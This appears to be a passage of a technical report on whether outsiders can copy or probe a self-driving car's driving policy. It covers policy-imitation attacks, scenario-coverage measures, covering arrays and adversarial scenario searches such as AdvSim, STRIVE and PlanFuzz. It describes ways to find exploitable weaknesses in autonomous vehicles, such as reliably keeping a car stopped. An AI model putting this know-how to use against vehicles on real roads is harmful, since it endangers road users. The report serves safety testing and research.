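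The 97% is the share of states in which the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the action probabilities of a PPO policy and its copy was below 0.05. That threshold is fairly loose: by the paper's formula, with natural logarithms, the divergence would be only 0.042 in a state where the original pushed left 50% of the time and the copy 70%. The remaining 3% of states would amount to about six steps in a 200-step episode. Still, a policy trained from scratch with the same algorithm differed from the original much more, so the copy had reproduced behaviour specific to the original.

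Both figures come from Cart-Pole. The standard PPO network for that task has two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, with about 4,600 weights in total. The paper doesn't report how many episodes the copying step used, so we can't tell how many observations a copy with 97% fidelity requires.

### A copy from ten episodes

In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) copied Cart-Pole policies. Their attacker recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps of the target's play (5,000 steps make ten full episodes), and the copy then trained further in a replica of the environment. The attacker could also see the reward at every step, which someone watching a car from the roadside cannot.

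After 100,000 training steps, the copies still played worse than the best possible policy, but they were good enough to use in attacks on the originals. One way to measure how closely a copy matches its original is to alter inputs slightly so that the copy's action changes, then count how often the original's action changes too. For a DQN policy, the original's action changed about 3 times per 500-step episode with 1,000 recorded steps, 78 times with 2,500 and 175 times with 5,000. For a PPO policy, the count rose less over the same range, from 75 to 113 to 174.

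### Candidates from the reward

In the offline phase of Sajid and colleagues' method, the attacker uses approximate knowledge of the reward to list candidate policies. In the online phase, the attacker discards any candidate whose actions differ from the target's by more than a tolerance ψ.

In the offline phase, the attacker samples settings of the network's weights on a grid, without observing the target. For each setting, they estimate the total reward it would earn and how quickly that reward changes as each weight changes. Training stops where small changes no longer increase the reward, so a solver searches for all the settings where the rate of change is close to zero. Each of these is a candidate for the target's weights.

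The researchers tested this on a pendulum and on "mountain car", a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley. They repeated the online phase 25 times for each.

| | Pendulum | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | 3 layers, 11 weights and biases | 3 layers of 13 neurons |
| Tolerance ψ | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Candidates from the offline phase | 2,047 | 9,136 |
| Observations | 150 | 150 |
| Candidates left, on average | 4.24 | 6.13 |
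| Candidates left, range | 1–13 | 2–23 |

Eliminating more than 99% of the candidates with 150 observations is impressive, but the attacker's success depended mostly on already knowing the reward. The tolerance for mountain car is also generous, because an error of 0.55 is more than a quarter of the task's usual action range of −1 to 1.

The method is also unlikely to scale. A grid with just two values for each weight has 2,048 points when there are 11 weights, and about 10⁶⁰ when there are 200. A coarser sample would weaken the guarantee, because the proof's error bound grows with the grid spacing. For a driving network with millions of weights, even a very coarse grid would have too many points to use.

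### Work since 2020

Later researchers have removed some of these requirements, though usually one at a time. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes Stealthy Imitation, a method by Zhuang and colleagues for an attacker who doesn't know which states the target normally encounters. The attacker sends the target invented states, trains a copy on its responses, and uses the disagreements between target and copy to make the invented states more realistic. The attacker must still be able to send the target any state.

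*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) builds its substitute using only recordings of safe runs, without querying the target. These recordings are closer to what a roadside observer has, although they contain more information than a camera would capture.

A copied policy has also worked on a physical machine. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) used 5 million recorded steps to clone a PPO policy for a robot that plays the tabletop game Klask. The clone ran on the real robot with no further training, but it was poor at recovering from errors, as it had been in simulation. It received 12 numbers describing the state of the game and returned two velocity commands. The researchers had full access to the original policy.

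No published study appears to have copied the planner of a commercial road vehicle in this way.

### Do the assumptions hold on the road?

The assumption that the copier can see the whole state is the one that fails most clearly for a self-driving car. The state in Cart-Pole is four numbers, but a car's network may take in half a minute of video from several cameras, along with a route and a map.

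Imitation is harder when the expert has information the student lacks, even if researchers control both. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) trained a student network to copy an expert driver in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and identified three mismatches. The expert reacted to road users that the student couldn't see. It knew other vehicles' speeds exactly, so it could safely drive in ways that were dangerous for a student with noisy sensors. It also knew its route in more detail. The student drove better after the researchers reduced what the expert could see and gave the student more information about the route. An outsider can't limit what a company's car senses, and when the car brakes for a child hidden behind a van, an observer on the pavement will think it is braking for the van.

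An outsider also cannot see the actions directly. Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, call this the "Physical Observation Gap". A camera records a robot's movement rather than its commands, with noise, on a different clock, and after the robot's mechanics have altered the signal. Suppose video fixes a car's position to within about 5 centimetres. An acceleration calculated from three frames a tenth of a second apart would have a typical error of about 12 metres per second squared, which is greater than a car's hardest braking. With frames a full second apart, the error would fall to about 0.12, but a short tap on the brakes would not show up. Some information about the commands survives, since Amir and colleagues could still detect a secret pattern in them from video of the robot's motion.

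The experiments also let the attacker run as many episodes as they wanted, which is only partly possible on the road. At ten decisions a second, the 5 million steps used for the Klask copy would take about 139 hours of driving. An owner who drove 90 minutes a day could record that much in about three months, while a bystander who saw each passing car for five seconds would need 100,000 sightings. Neither could restart a scene at will, and the adversarial method would also need a simulator in which other drivers react realistically to the copy.

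A commercial driving network is vastly larger than any of those tested, and too large to list candidate weights for, as Sajid and colleagues do with small ones. Size matters less for cloning, which only has to match the network's outputs, and Tesla's network has just two. The bigger obstacle for cloning is the number of different situations in which those outputs have to be right.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the target learned its policy with one algorithm from a known list. That is doubtful for a commercial car, which may combine imitation, reinforcement learning and a separate layer of safety checks. They describe extracting a combination of several models as an unsolved problem.

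The last assumption is that the policy stays fixed, but software updates change it, and remote staff sometimes step in between updates. Deliberate variation can be much worse for a copier. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020) trained a pair of policies so that a clone of their combined behaviour would perform badly. After a million recorded steps, the clone scored −45.18, compared with −9 for the best possible policy and about −44.5 for a random one. A fleet running two software versions might slightly confuse a copier in the same way if the recordings didn't show which version each car had.

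### Starting from a public driving model

An outsider could start with a network that already drives and adjust it to match the target, instead of training a new one. Such a network can recognise lanes and vehicles and behaves sensibly in ordinary traffic. The American company comma.ai, for example, publishes the code and trained networks of openpilot, a driver-assistance system that owners can fit to ordinary cars. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar shortcut, starting from a policy that the attacker has already trained with the same algorithm.

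Public driving data is also plentiful, at least in simulation. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) describes two popular sources of expert driving in CARLA. Bench2Drive is a set of recordings of an expert trained by reinforcement learning, and PDM-Lite is a rule-based expert that researchers can run to generate new recordings. The paper uses new recordings from PDM-Lite because Bench2Drive has known labelling errors. Researchers could also query PDM-Lite in step 3 of DAgger, which makes it a convenient target for testing a copying method before trying it on a car whose planner is secret.

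None of this shows how a particular company's car drives differently from other good drivers. Waymo's open dataset comes closer, because it includes readings from the company's own sensors along with the car's movements. That helps with hidden inputs, but the recordings are short, leave out exchanges with remote staff, and can't show how later software behaves. Public models also don't reveal a company's reward function, which Sajid and colleagues need.

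A public model may be more useful for finding where the target drives unusually. An outsider could run it on recordings of the target and note where its predictions differ from what the target did. Some differences would be errors in the model, and others would come from things that the target's sensors detected and the outsider's missed. The rest would be good places to look for the company's own rules. A few staged probes of each situation could help to tell these three causes apart.

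## How many traffic situations must be covered

An outsider who tests a self-driving car by staging traffic situations has to decide how many to try before trusting a description of the car's policy. *Scenario coverage* is the share of relevant traffic situations in which the outsider has observed the car. Coverage calculated from the same recordings can be near 100% or near zero, depending on what counts as a separate situation.

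| Coverage of | What the outsider counts | Example from the toy planner |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Values of each variable, one variable at a time | Slow and fast driving; short and long gaps |
| Combinations | Values that occurred together | A long gap while driving slowly |
| Modes | Rules or internal states of the planner that have operated | Making room, carrying on, waiting, driving round |
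| Exposure | The share of real driving that consists of situations already seen | Nearly all of an ordinary commute |

Suppose an outsider watches the toy planner in steady traffic and sorts its speeds into five bands and its gaps into five bands. Speed and gap rise together, so each speed band occurs with only one gap band. All ten bands occur, so coverage of variables is 100%. The outsider has seen the car both make room for merging cars and carry on, so both outcomes of the merging rule are covered. Steady traffic may also be most of what the car meets. But only 5 of the 25 combinations of speed and gap have occurred, and the missing 20 include those needed to tell whether the rule depends on distance or speed. The outsider can therefore score high on three of the four counts and still have the wrong rule.

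### How safety testers count

Manufacturers have the same problem, although they can see inside the software. Proving a car safe by road testing alone would take billions of kilometres, according to *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), so testers work with scenarios instead. A *scene* is a snapshot of the road and everyone on it, and a *scenario* is the way a series of scenes unfolds. A *scenario category* groups scenarios of one kind, such as those in which another car cuts in. Testers try to cover the *operational design domain*, the roads, weather, times and other conditions for which the maker designed the system. Researchers define "scene", "situation" and "scenario" inconsistently, according to work cited in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

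The review by de Gelder, Singh and colleagues takes two requirements for a good coverage measure from earlier work on testing robots. The measure should be a percentage, and 100% should be achievable in practice. Miles driven can't be expressed as a percentage of coverage because they have no upper limit. The number of failures found is also unsuitable, because nobody knows how many there are to find.

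de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, propose a measure that meets both. It labels scenarios with tags, such as "rain" or "truck", and checks whether each tag has occurred often enough in each category:

Coverage(*n*) = Σ min(*n*, *N*(*L*, *C*)) / (*n* × number of tags × number of categories)

*N*(*L*, *C*) is the number of recorded scenarios in category *C* with tag *L*, and *n* is the number the tester wants for each pairing of a tag with a category. The sum runs over all these pairings. The minimum caps each pairing's count at *n*, so extra recordings of one pairing can't make up for a lack of another. Suppose an outsider wants ten examples of each pairing, and has 25 merges in rain, 10 merges in the dark, 4 obstacles in rain and no obstacles in the dark. Coverage is (10 + 10 + 4 + 0)/40, or 60%.

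The three researchers applied the measure to drone recordings of more than 40,000 kilometres of driving on German motorways, using 10 categories and 18 tags. Every tag occurred at least ten times in every category, so coverage was 100% for *n* = 10. Coverage fell for larger values of *n* because some categories were much rarer than others. The recordings contained 102,308 cases of following a steadily moving vehicle but only 819 of merging into an occupied lane.

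A second measure, the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario, was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, no other vehicle fitted any of the ten descriptions. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would have raised the figure to 100% without any new recordings. The researchers point out that using just two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would also give 100%. A coverage percentage therefore means little unless the list of categories is reported with it.

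Measures of mode coverage usually require access to the software. The 2025 review describes *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's units that become active during testing, and *parameter coverage*, which counts a planner's parameter as covered if changing its value would change the result of a simulated scenario. An outsider can't compute either measure. They can count the modes they recognise from the car's movements, but they can't tell from that count whether the software has rules that have never operated.

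Regulators are starting to demand evidence of coverage without fixing an amount. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent governments the draft, Regulation 185, on 30 July, and it becomes law after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. Foretellix, which sells coverage software, quotes the draft in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* as requiring manufacturers to state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind their claim of reasonable coverage. The manufacturer would choose the targets and defend them to an assessor. The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), which proposes an explanation of one of the paragraphs on scenarios, asks manufacturers to justify the number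 they picked. Its revised text drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for setting sample sizes.

An outsider can't borrow a target number from these rules, and usually doesn't have the maker's full description of the operational design domain either.

### Ten variables at five levels

Suppose a planner's decision depends on ten variables, such as speed, gap, rain and light, and the outsider divides each into five levels. That gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, and ten levels each would give 10 billion. The choice of levels is partly arbitrary. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that safety standards require good coverage of the operating conditions but leave the boundaries between levels to more specialised standards or to expert judgement.

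Software testers avoid such numbers by covering every *pair* of values instead of every full combination. NIST, the US standards agency, calls a table of tests that does this a *covering array*. With four yes-or-no variables there are 16 combinations, but five tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Rain | Dark | Car ahead | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
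| 3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | No | No | No | Yes |

In any two columns, all four combinations of "yes" and "no" appear at least once. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of variables. Twenty variables with five levels each have about 95 trillion combinations, but 45 tests cover every pair of values. Deleting ten columns from that table leaves a valid table for ten variables, so ten variables, which have 9,765,625 combinations, need at most 45 tests. They need at least 25, because any two variables have 5 × 5 pairs of values and each test covers only one of those pairs.

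Pairwise testing can miss anything that depends on three variables at once. Suppose a car brakes for reflections on a wet road at night, but only when it has no car ahead to follow. None of the five tests combines rain and darkness with an empty lane, so the outsider would never see it. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that a single value caused about 40% of a web server's failures and a combination of two caused another 30%, so pairwise tests would be sure to trigger only about 70%. Combinations of up to three accounted for almost 90%. If each variable has five levels, covering every combination of three variables takes at least 125 tests, and covering every combination of four takes at least 625. Those are still small numbers, but nobody knows whether the quirks of a driving network involve as few variables as the faults of a web server.

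Covering arrays also suit a tester looking for crashes better than an outsider looking for rules. If the car brakes in test 1, the cause could be the rain, the darkness, the car ahead, the cyclist or some combination of these. A tester who knows how the software should behave can see that something is wrong and then look at the code. An outsider has to run more tests, changing one variable at a time, to find out what caused the braking.

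The same idea works on existing recordings. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* observes that any set of tests covers some proportion of the pairs, triples and larger combinations, even if nobody designed it to. An owner with a month of dashcam footage could calculate that proportion, list the missing pairs and stage only those.

Measuring a threshold takes more than one probe per situation. The search described earlier for the gap at which a car makes room took 60 probes. Repeating it at five speeds, in four kinds of weather, by day and by night would take 2,400 probes across 40 conditions. Testing only enough conditions to cover every pair of values, such as each speed with each kind of weather, would take 1,200 probes across 20 conditions.

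For the toy planner, most of that work is unnecessary because *G* is 20 metres in all 40 conditions. An outsider who suspected this could do the full search in one condition and then, in each of the other 39, stage ten merges with a gap slightly below the threshold and ten with a gap slightly above it. This would take 60 + 39 × 20 = 840 probes if the car behaved as expected, and would otherwise show which conditions needed a full search.

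### Situations that hardly ever occur

These counts assume that the outsider can produce each situation. Someone who can only watch has to wait for it. If a trigger occurs at random about once in 10,000 miles, the chance of not seeing it in *m* miles is roughly e^(−*m*/10,000). After 10,000 miles the chance of having seen it at least once is only 63%. For a 95% chance, the outsider needs

*m* = 10,000 × ln 20 ≈ 30,000 miles

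One sighting shows that the response exists but gives little information about what triggers it. An outsider would have to observe about 157,000 miles of driving to have a 95% chance of seeing the response at least ten times. Waymo's fleet has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, enough for about 20,000 occurrences of such a response, but a bystander sees only a tiny fraction of them.

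*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer et al., 2026) states that safety-critical interactions account for less than 0.03% of real-world driving time, a widely repeated figure. It cites *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025), in which Waymo researchers measured something slightly different.

Xu and colleagues searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for "long-tail" scenes with a mixture of hand-written criteria and an AI model. The search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.11%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of those, so about 0.032% of the original miles remained, or roughly one in 3,100.

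The figure is a share of miles, so if cars drive at half their usual speed in such scenes, the share of time would be about twice as high. The scenes also include construction zones, animals and furniture on the road. Many of them may not be dangerous, so the share of safety-critical interactions could be much smaller. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, a page announcing a competition that uses the same data, gives 0.003%, a tenth of the paper's figure. The page doesn't show a calculation, and the mile counts in the paper support the higher figure.

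As a rough guide, an outsider who passively observed 30,000 miles of driving would see only about ten miles of long-tail driving. Xu and colleagues sort their scenes into 11 categories, so the observer would see less than a mile of each on average.

### Waiting and staging

If the outsider knows the trigger and can reproduce it, ten staged probes can replace those 157,000 miles. Traffic cones are easy to set out, but a school bus with its stop arms extended is much harder to arrange, and an outsider can't stage a citywide power cut. Seyam and colleagues say that safety, cost and legal constraints prevent even the cars' developers from staging safety-critical situations at scale.

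The advantage of waiting is that it can turn up responses nobody thought to test. Few people would have staged a row of dead traffic lights to see whether Waymo's cars would queue for remote help. An outsider can also shorten the wait by driving where a trigger is common. If it is 20 times as common on a school route in the morning as in average driving, 1,500 miles there will yield about as many examples as 30,000 average miles. The two methods work best in sequence, with recordings to find surprising behaviour and then probes to work out what caused it.

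A list of situations that were difficult for another company's planner is only a partial guide to a car's weaknesses. Seyam and colleagues ran the same automated search for collisions against substitutes for two research planners. For the first, the search found mostly cars cutting in and almost no head-on threats, while for the second it found a mixture of cut-ins, head-on approaches and cars braking in front. An outsider who tested the second planner only with the situations found for the first would miss some of its weaknesses.

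### What makes the task smaller or larger

Most variables probably don't matter to most decisions. If only four of the ten affect whether the car makes room, 625 combinations remain instead of 9,765,625. The number also falls if the planner consists of separate rules. Three rules that each use three variables have 3 × 125 = 375 combinations in total.

The outsider has to find out which variables matter, though. In their 2025 review, de Gelder and colleagues give the example of a system that responds to the colour of the vehicle in front. A description of the traffic situation must include colour for that system, but including it for any other would waste effort. The outsider can save tests by changing several doubtful variables at once. If the car behaves as before, probably none of them matters in that situation, although two effects could cancel out and a variable could still matter at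 a different speed.

Smoothness also reduces the work, because each observation limits what the car can do in similar situations. Traffic law helps too. A car almost certainly stops at a red light, so an outsider can check this a few times and spend the remaining effort on decisions that the law leaves open, such as how large a gap to leave for a merging car. But cars don't always follow the law. Waymo issued a recall over cars entering closed freeway lanes, a situation that an outsider relying on the law would have skipped.

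The car's memory can cancel out all these reductions. If its response depends on the previous condition as well as the current one, the 40 conditions become 1,600 ordered pairs, which require 96,000 probes at 60 per pair. One hidden yes-or-no variable, such as whether a remote agent has answered, doubles the number of situations.

Bisection quickly finds a sharp switch along a single variable, but switches that enclose a small pocket of situations are much harder to find. Suppose a car behaves oddly only when each of four variables is within a particular tenth of its range. The pocket then takes up one ten-thousandth of the possible situations, and an outsider picking situations at random needs about 30,000 probes for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Bisection can locate the pocket's edges only after a probe has landed inside.

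### Failures with safe neighbours

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues at the British company Five AI found planner failures that seem to lie in pockets like this (*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, 2023). They tested two planners as black boxes in the CARLA simulator, using five scenarios that included overtaking a stationary vehicle and turning across oncoming traffic. One planner chose its path by optimisation, and the other followed its lane using the Intelligent Driver Model.

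The researchers altered the planner's perception of the traffic but not the traffic itself. They could shift or rotate another vehicle as the planner perceived it, or delete it from the planner's view for a moment. They first deleted one vehicle for the whole scenario to see whether this caused a collision. If it did, they used bisection to find a much shorter deletion that still caused one. A random search then restored as many of the missing detections as it could and added small position errors, keeping only changes that improved overall perception quality and still led to a collision.

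In one left turn, the planner crashed with final errors of only one missed detection among 390 and an average position error of 6 centimetres. Lane-following was harder to break. Even the attack with the fewest missed detections needed 63, against 410 correct ones.

Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues adjusted the system until it completed 100 runs of each scenario with typical random perception errors and no collisions. A hundred runs without a collision are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and they are even weaker evidence of safety here because the system was adjusted until it passed.

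They then checked how large each pocket of failures was by adding increasingly strong random changes to the errors that had caused collisions. The share of runs that still failed fell quickly, while the standard measures of perception quality declined more slowly. This means that similar errors could score equally well on those measures without causing a collision. The researchers describe the failures as relatively isolated.

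Isolated failures make it hard to establish by sampling that a planner has none, since a safe result at one point is little evidence about points close by. They matter much less to a competitor who wants a copy for ordinary traffic, because small pockets of failure add little to the average error. It helps an attacker that such failures are easy to overlook when testing a car, but they are also hard to trigger on a road, where nobody can control a planner's perception to within 6 centimetres.

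The study varied perception errors rather than traffic situations, so it is only indirect evidence about the latter. It also covered just two planners and excluded end-to-end systems. Still, perception errors differ slightly every time someone repeats a probe, so a car could fail once in a staged scene and then pass the next nine attempts. An outsider who judged the car by its most frequent result would dismiss the failure as noise.

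### Whether an outsider can know that coverage is complete

An outsider can test every condition on their own list, such as the 40 for the merging threshold, but by Moore's result they can't show from observation alone that the list includes everything the planner responds to. The isolated failures suggest that gaps between tested points may matter even if the planner has no memory.

One approach is to keep recording until no new situations appear. The 2025 review describes a way to measure this by counting the distinct sequences of manoeuvres in a set of recordings. The count should level off eventually, but nobody knows at what number, so it can't be converted into a percentage of coverage.

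It is easier to estimate how often the car will meet a new kind of situation. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a rule for this, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If an outsider has recorded 6,000 encounters and 12 of them are the only one of their kind, about 0.2% of future encounters should be of a kind not yet seen. This is useful for predicting ordinary driving, but the rule doesn't estimate how many unseen kinds there are or what the car will do in them. It also assumes that traffic stays the same and that the outsider sorts encounters by the features that matter to the planner. For example, if the planner responds differently to red and blue cars but the outsider counts them as the same kind, the estimate will be too low.

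A software update can invalidate earlier results, but the outsider can check for changes by repeating a random sample of the probes. Suppose they repeat 59 of the 2,400 probes after an update and get the same response every time. If the car responds consistently, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 2,400 responses have changed. They would probably miss a change to a single rare response.

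## Finding one usable weakness without recovering the policy

A copy of a driving policy has to be accurate in many situations, but an attacker may need only one in which the car reliably does something harmful or foolish. The toy planner, for example, won't drive round an obstacle until the next lane is clear, so it stays stopped for as long as that lane is occupied. Someone who noticed this could keep the car stopped without knowing any of the planner's three numbers.

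Finding one weakness also takes much less work than finding them all. Suppose a planner has nine separate weaknesses, each occupying one ten-thousandth of the possible situations, and a searcher tries situations at random. The first weakness turns up after about 10,000/9 ≈ 1,100 tries on average. Finding all nine takes about

10,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/9) ≈ 28,000 tries

and the searcher still wouldn't know whether there was a tenth.

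A single failure in a simulator isn't necessarily usable. The attacker has to be able to reproduce the situation on a road, and the car has to respond the same way often enough for the attacker to rely on it.

### Automated search in simulation

In most automated searches, a program repeatedly proposes a traffic situation, runs the planner in it, scores how badly the planner does, and uses the score to choose the next situation. The program needs only the planner's output, so the planner can be a black box.

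Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, applied this loop to complete driving systems, from lidar data to planned path. Their program took a recorded traffic scene, changed how one nearby vehicle moved, and searched for the movement with the highest score:

*L* = *l*_IL + Σ *l*_col + Σ *c*

The first term measures how far the planned path departs from the human driver's recorded path. The second adds up penalties for collisions over the length of the plan, and the third does the same for lane violations and uncomfortable driving. The researchers dropped the third term in most experiments because they cared mainly about collisions. The altered vehicle had to move as a real car could, and it wasn't allowed to hit anyone else or cross the human driver's original path at a time that would cause a collision, so at least one safe path remained. After each change, a simulator redrew the lidar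 data, accounting for whatever the vehicle now hid from view.

Across four research systems, the average share of scenes with a collision rose from 13.9% to 32.8%. In some scenes, the planner avoided the altered vehicle and hit another road user. A system that crashes in 13.9% of scenes without being attacked is nowhere near roadworthy, but the test accounts for part of that rate. Each system received one second of data and then followed a fixed five-second plan, whereas a real car replans many times a second and could correct some of these mistakes. The researchers had also picked scenes with a lot of interaction between vehicles.

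The number of runs needed depended heavily on the search method. Against P3, the system with the fewest collisions in the original scenes, a genetic algorithm used 1,600 runs per scene and raised the collision rate from 8.5% to 23.3%. Bayesian optimisation raised it to 28.5% with 75 runs per scene, or about four minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). This method keeps a running estimate of how the score depends on the other vehicle's movement, and next tries a movement for which the estimate is high or very uncertain. The estimate models only the score in one scene, which is much easier to learn than a driving policy. With 75 runs per scene and a rise of 20 percentage points in the collision rate, each additional collision took about 375 runs.

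Adding more attacking vehicles did not consistently raise the collision rate, which was 32.0% with one, 33.5% with two and 26.9% with five in the same experiment. Wang and colleagues suggest that it is harder to find plausible movements for several vehicles at once.

Rempe, Philion and colleagues, in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, sped up the search with a rough stand-in for the planner. Their system, STRIVE, assumes perfect perception and attacks only the planner. It uses a neural network, trained on real traffic, that turns a short list of numbers for each vehicle into a realistic path. One of those vehicles represents the planner. Each round of the search has two parts:

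1. The real planner drives through the proposed scene, and STRIVE adjusts the stand-in to follow the same path.
2. STRIVE adjusts the other vehicles so that one of them comes closer to hitting the stand-in.

STRIVE uses the network to calculate which changes will bring the vehicles closer together, instead of finding them by trial and error. A ten-vehicle scene took 6 to 7 minutes. Estimating the effect of each change by running the planner repeatedly was about 40 times slower.

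The researchers kept fewer than 500 of 1,200 recorded scenes, choosing those that looked most promising. In those scenes, STRIVE raised the collision rate of a simple rule-based planner from 1.2% to 27.4%. The stand-in's path differed from the real planner's by an average of 1.23 metres, or 30% of the car's length. That would be poor accuracy for a working copy, but it was enough to find collisions, and the stand-in only had to match the planner in one scene at a time.

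The collisions also exposed one of the planner's rules, which was that it could not change lanes to avoid a crash. This made head-on crashes the most common type. The researchers already knew the rule because they had built the planner, but an outsider could have worked it out by sorting the crashes by type.

### Collisions that nobody could have avoided

A crash in one of these searches may reveal nothing about the planner, because another driver can hit a car whatever its policy. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore replayed each collision with the planner replaced by a model of a careful and competent driver, a standard taken from UN rules on automated lane keeping. They attributed the crash to the planner only if the careful driver would have avoided it.

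By their main model, the careful driver would have avoided only 7.3% of the collisions that STRIVE produced, whereas Rempe and colleagues found a safe way out of 86.8% of their collisions with the rule-based planner. The two studies tested different planners and defined an avoidable collision differently. STRIVE's check looked for any path that would have avoided the crash, with the other vehicle's movements known in advance. The careful driver could only brake along its original path, after a reaction delay. A crash that could be avoided only by swerving would therefore count as avoidable under STRIVE's check but not under the careful-driver model.

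The second test seems closer to what an attacker interested in the planner should care about, although its careful driver oddly cannot steer. Xiao and colleagues trained their own system, CARS, to produce conflicts that build up over a sustained approach. The careful driver would have avoided 88.7% of the collisions CARS caused, which makes them much better candidates for genuine weaknesses.

### Cars that stop for no good reason

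In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for the opposite fault, in which a planner stops or abandons a manoeuvre unnecessarily. They used their tool, PlanFuzz, to test planners from two open-source driving systems: two versions from Apollo, made by the Chinese company Baidu, and one from Autoware.

A needless stop is harder to define than a collision. The researchers wrote conditions under which a car should keep driving, based on ordinary driving norms. For example, a car following its lane shouldn't stop because of a stationary object entirely off the road. PlanFuzz then placed objects, vehicles and pedestrians in ways that met these conditions, and searched for cases where the planner stopped the car anyway.

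It found nine flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Eight of them could keep the car from reaching its destination, and the ninth could cause an emergency stop. In some cases the planner stopped permanently because of boxes or bicycles beside an empty road. In others it stopped for a pedestrian who was standing still or already leaving the crossing, or failed to change into an empty lane because of a car behind it.

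One flaw was probably a programming error. Wan and colleagues trace the other eight to overly cautious safety margins and rules. For example, both systems kept a fixed sideways distance from stationary objects. On a narrow road, that distance could extend into an empty lane and make the planner treat the lane as blocked. These flaws are hard to fix because a smaller margin may be less safe.

The researchers tested a little more than the planner alone. In a full simulation, an Autoware car was still stopped after half an hour, although the road ahead was open. They also drove a real car by hand past two roadside objects and recorded its sensor data. Given these recordings, the Autoware planner chose to stop in every frame, but it wasn't controlling the car.

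PlanFuzz needs the source code because it scores each scene by how close the program came to the line of code that orders a stop. The researchers removed parts of the tool to see how much this mattered.

| Version | Flaws found | Average time per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9 | 46 seconds |
| No guidance from the code | 9 | 208 seconds |
| No rules on where to place objects | 9 | 165 seconds |
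| General-purpose testing tool with neither | 0 | Stopped after 24 hours |

Reading the planner's code made the search about 4.5 times faster, but the search still found every flaw without it. Someone who could only run the planner and see its decisions might therefore have found the flaws too, if they had a good definition of a needless stop. The measured times understate the full effort, because each run began from a scene in which PlanFuzz had already found the flaw. Someone starting from scratch would also have to search many scenes that reveal no flaw.

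The nine flaws are in rule-based software. In 2022 Wan and colleagues could describe learned planners as experimental, but that is no longer true. A neural planner may have no fixed margin in its code, but it could have learned to be equally cautious, and any separate safety check might contain similar margins.

### From one planner to another

Everyone who ran these searches could run the planner thousands of times. A bystander or an owner can't do that with a company's software, so they would have to search on a surrogate and hope the result transfers.

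Wang and colleagues measured transfer directly by running each of their four systems in the scenes they had found against the other three. The table gives the percentage of scenes with a collision. The "imitation" system copies human driving without a separate step for predicting other traffic, while NMP, PLT and P3 all predict it.

| Scenes | Imitation | NMP | PLT | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with no attack | 20.4 | 14.5 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
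| Found against imitation | 25.2 | 17.1 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
| Found against NMP | 24.9 | 42.2 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Found against PLT | 21.2 | 21.5 | 31.6 | 13.1 |
| Found against P3 | 26.4 | 24.2 | 22.2 | 32.0 |

The two best systems, PLT and P3, crashed less often in scenes found against the imitation system than in the original traffic, even though the imitation system was the most crash-prone of the four in ordinary scenes. Scenes found against P3 transferred best. They raised NMP's collision rate by 9.7 points, compared with 27.7 for scenes aimed at NMP itself, and PLT's by 10.1 points, compared with 19.5. An attacker might therefore keep a third to a half of the effect with a good surrogate and none with a bad one.

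### A surrogate with the planner's own decision-making part

In October 2026, Seyam and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz published a study of what a much better surrogate can do. They aimed to generate dangerous scenes for retraining two public research planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, which use video from six cameras.

Searching with the real planners would have been very slow, because every new scene needs realistic video. Rendering one clip of 5.4 seconds took about 1.4 GPU-hours. The researchers avoided this by building a surrogate that doesn't need video:

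π̂(*b*) = *f*_head(*A*_θ(*b*))

Here *b* is a plain description of the scene, with the position and recent motion of each vehicle, the lanes, the car's own state and its navigation command. *f*_head is the planning head, the last part of the planner's network, which turns the network's internal representation of the scene into a path. The researchers copied it from the real planner and left its weights unchanged. *A*_θ is a small adapter that converts *b* into the representation the head takes as input. They trained only the adapter, which has 0.83 million weights, compared with 86.2 million for the whole of SparseDrive and 92.1 million for DiffusionDrive.

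The adapter was trained to reproduce the internal picture and the path that the real planner produced on recorded drives. This skips the planner's perception, but the omission is not serious, because each planner had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of its collisions in a simulator.

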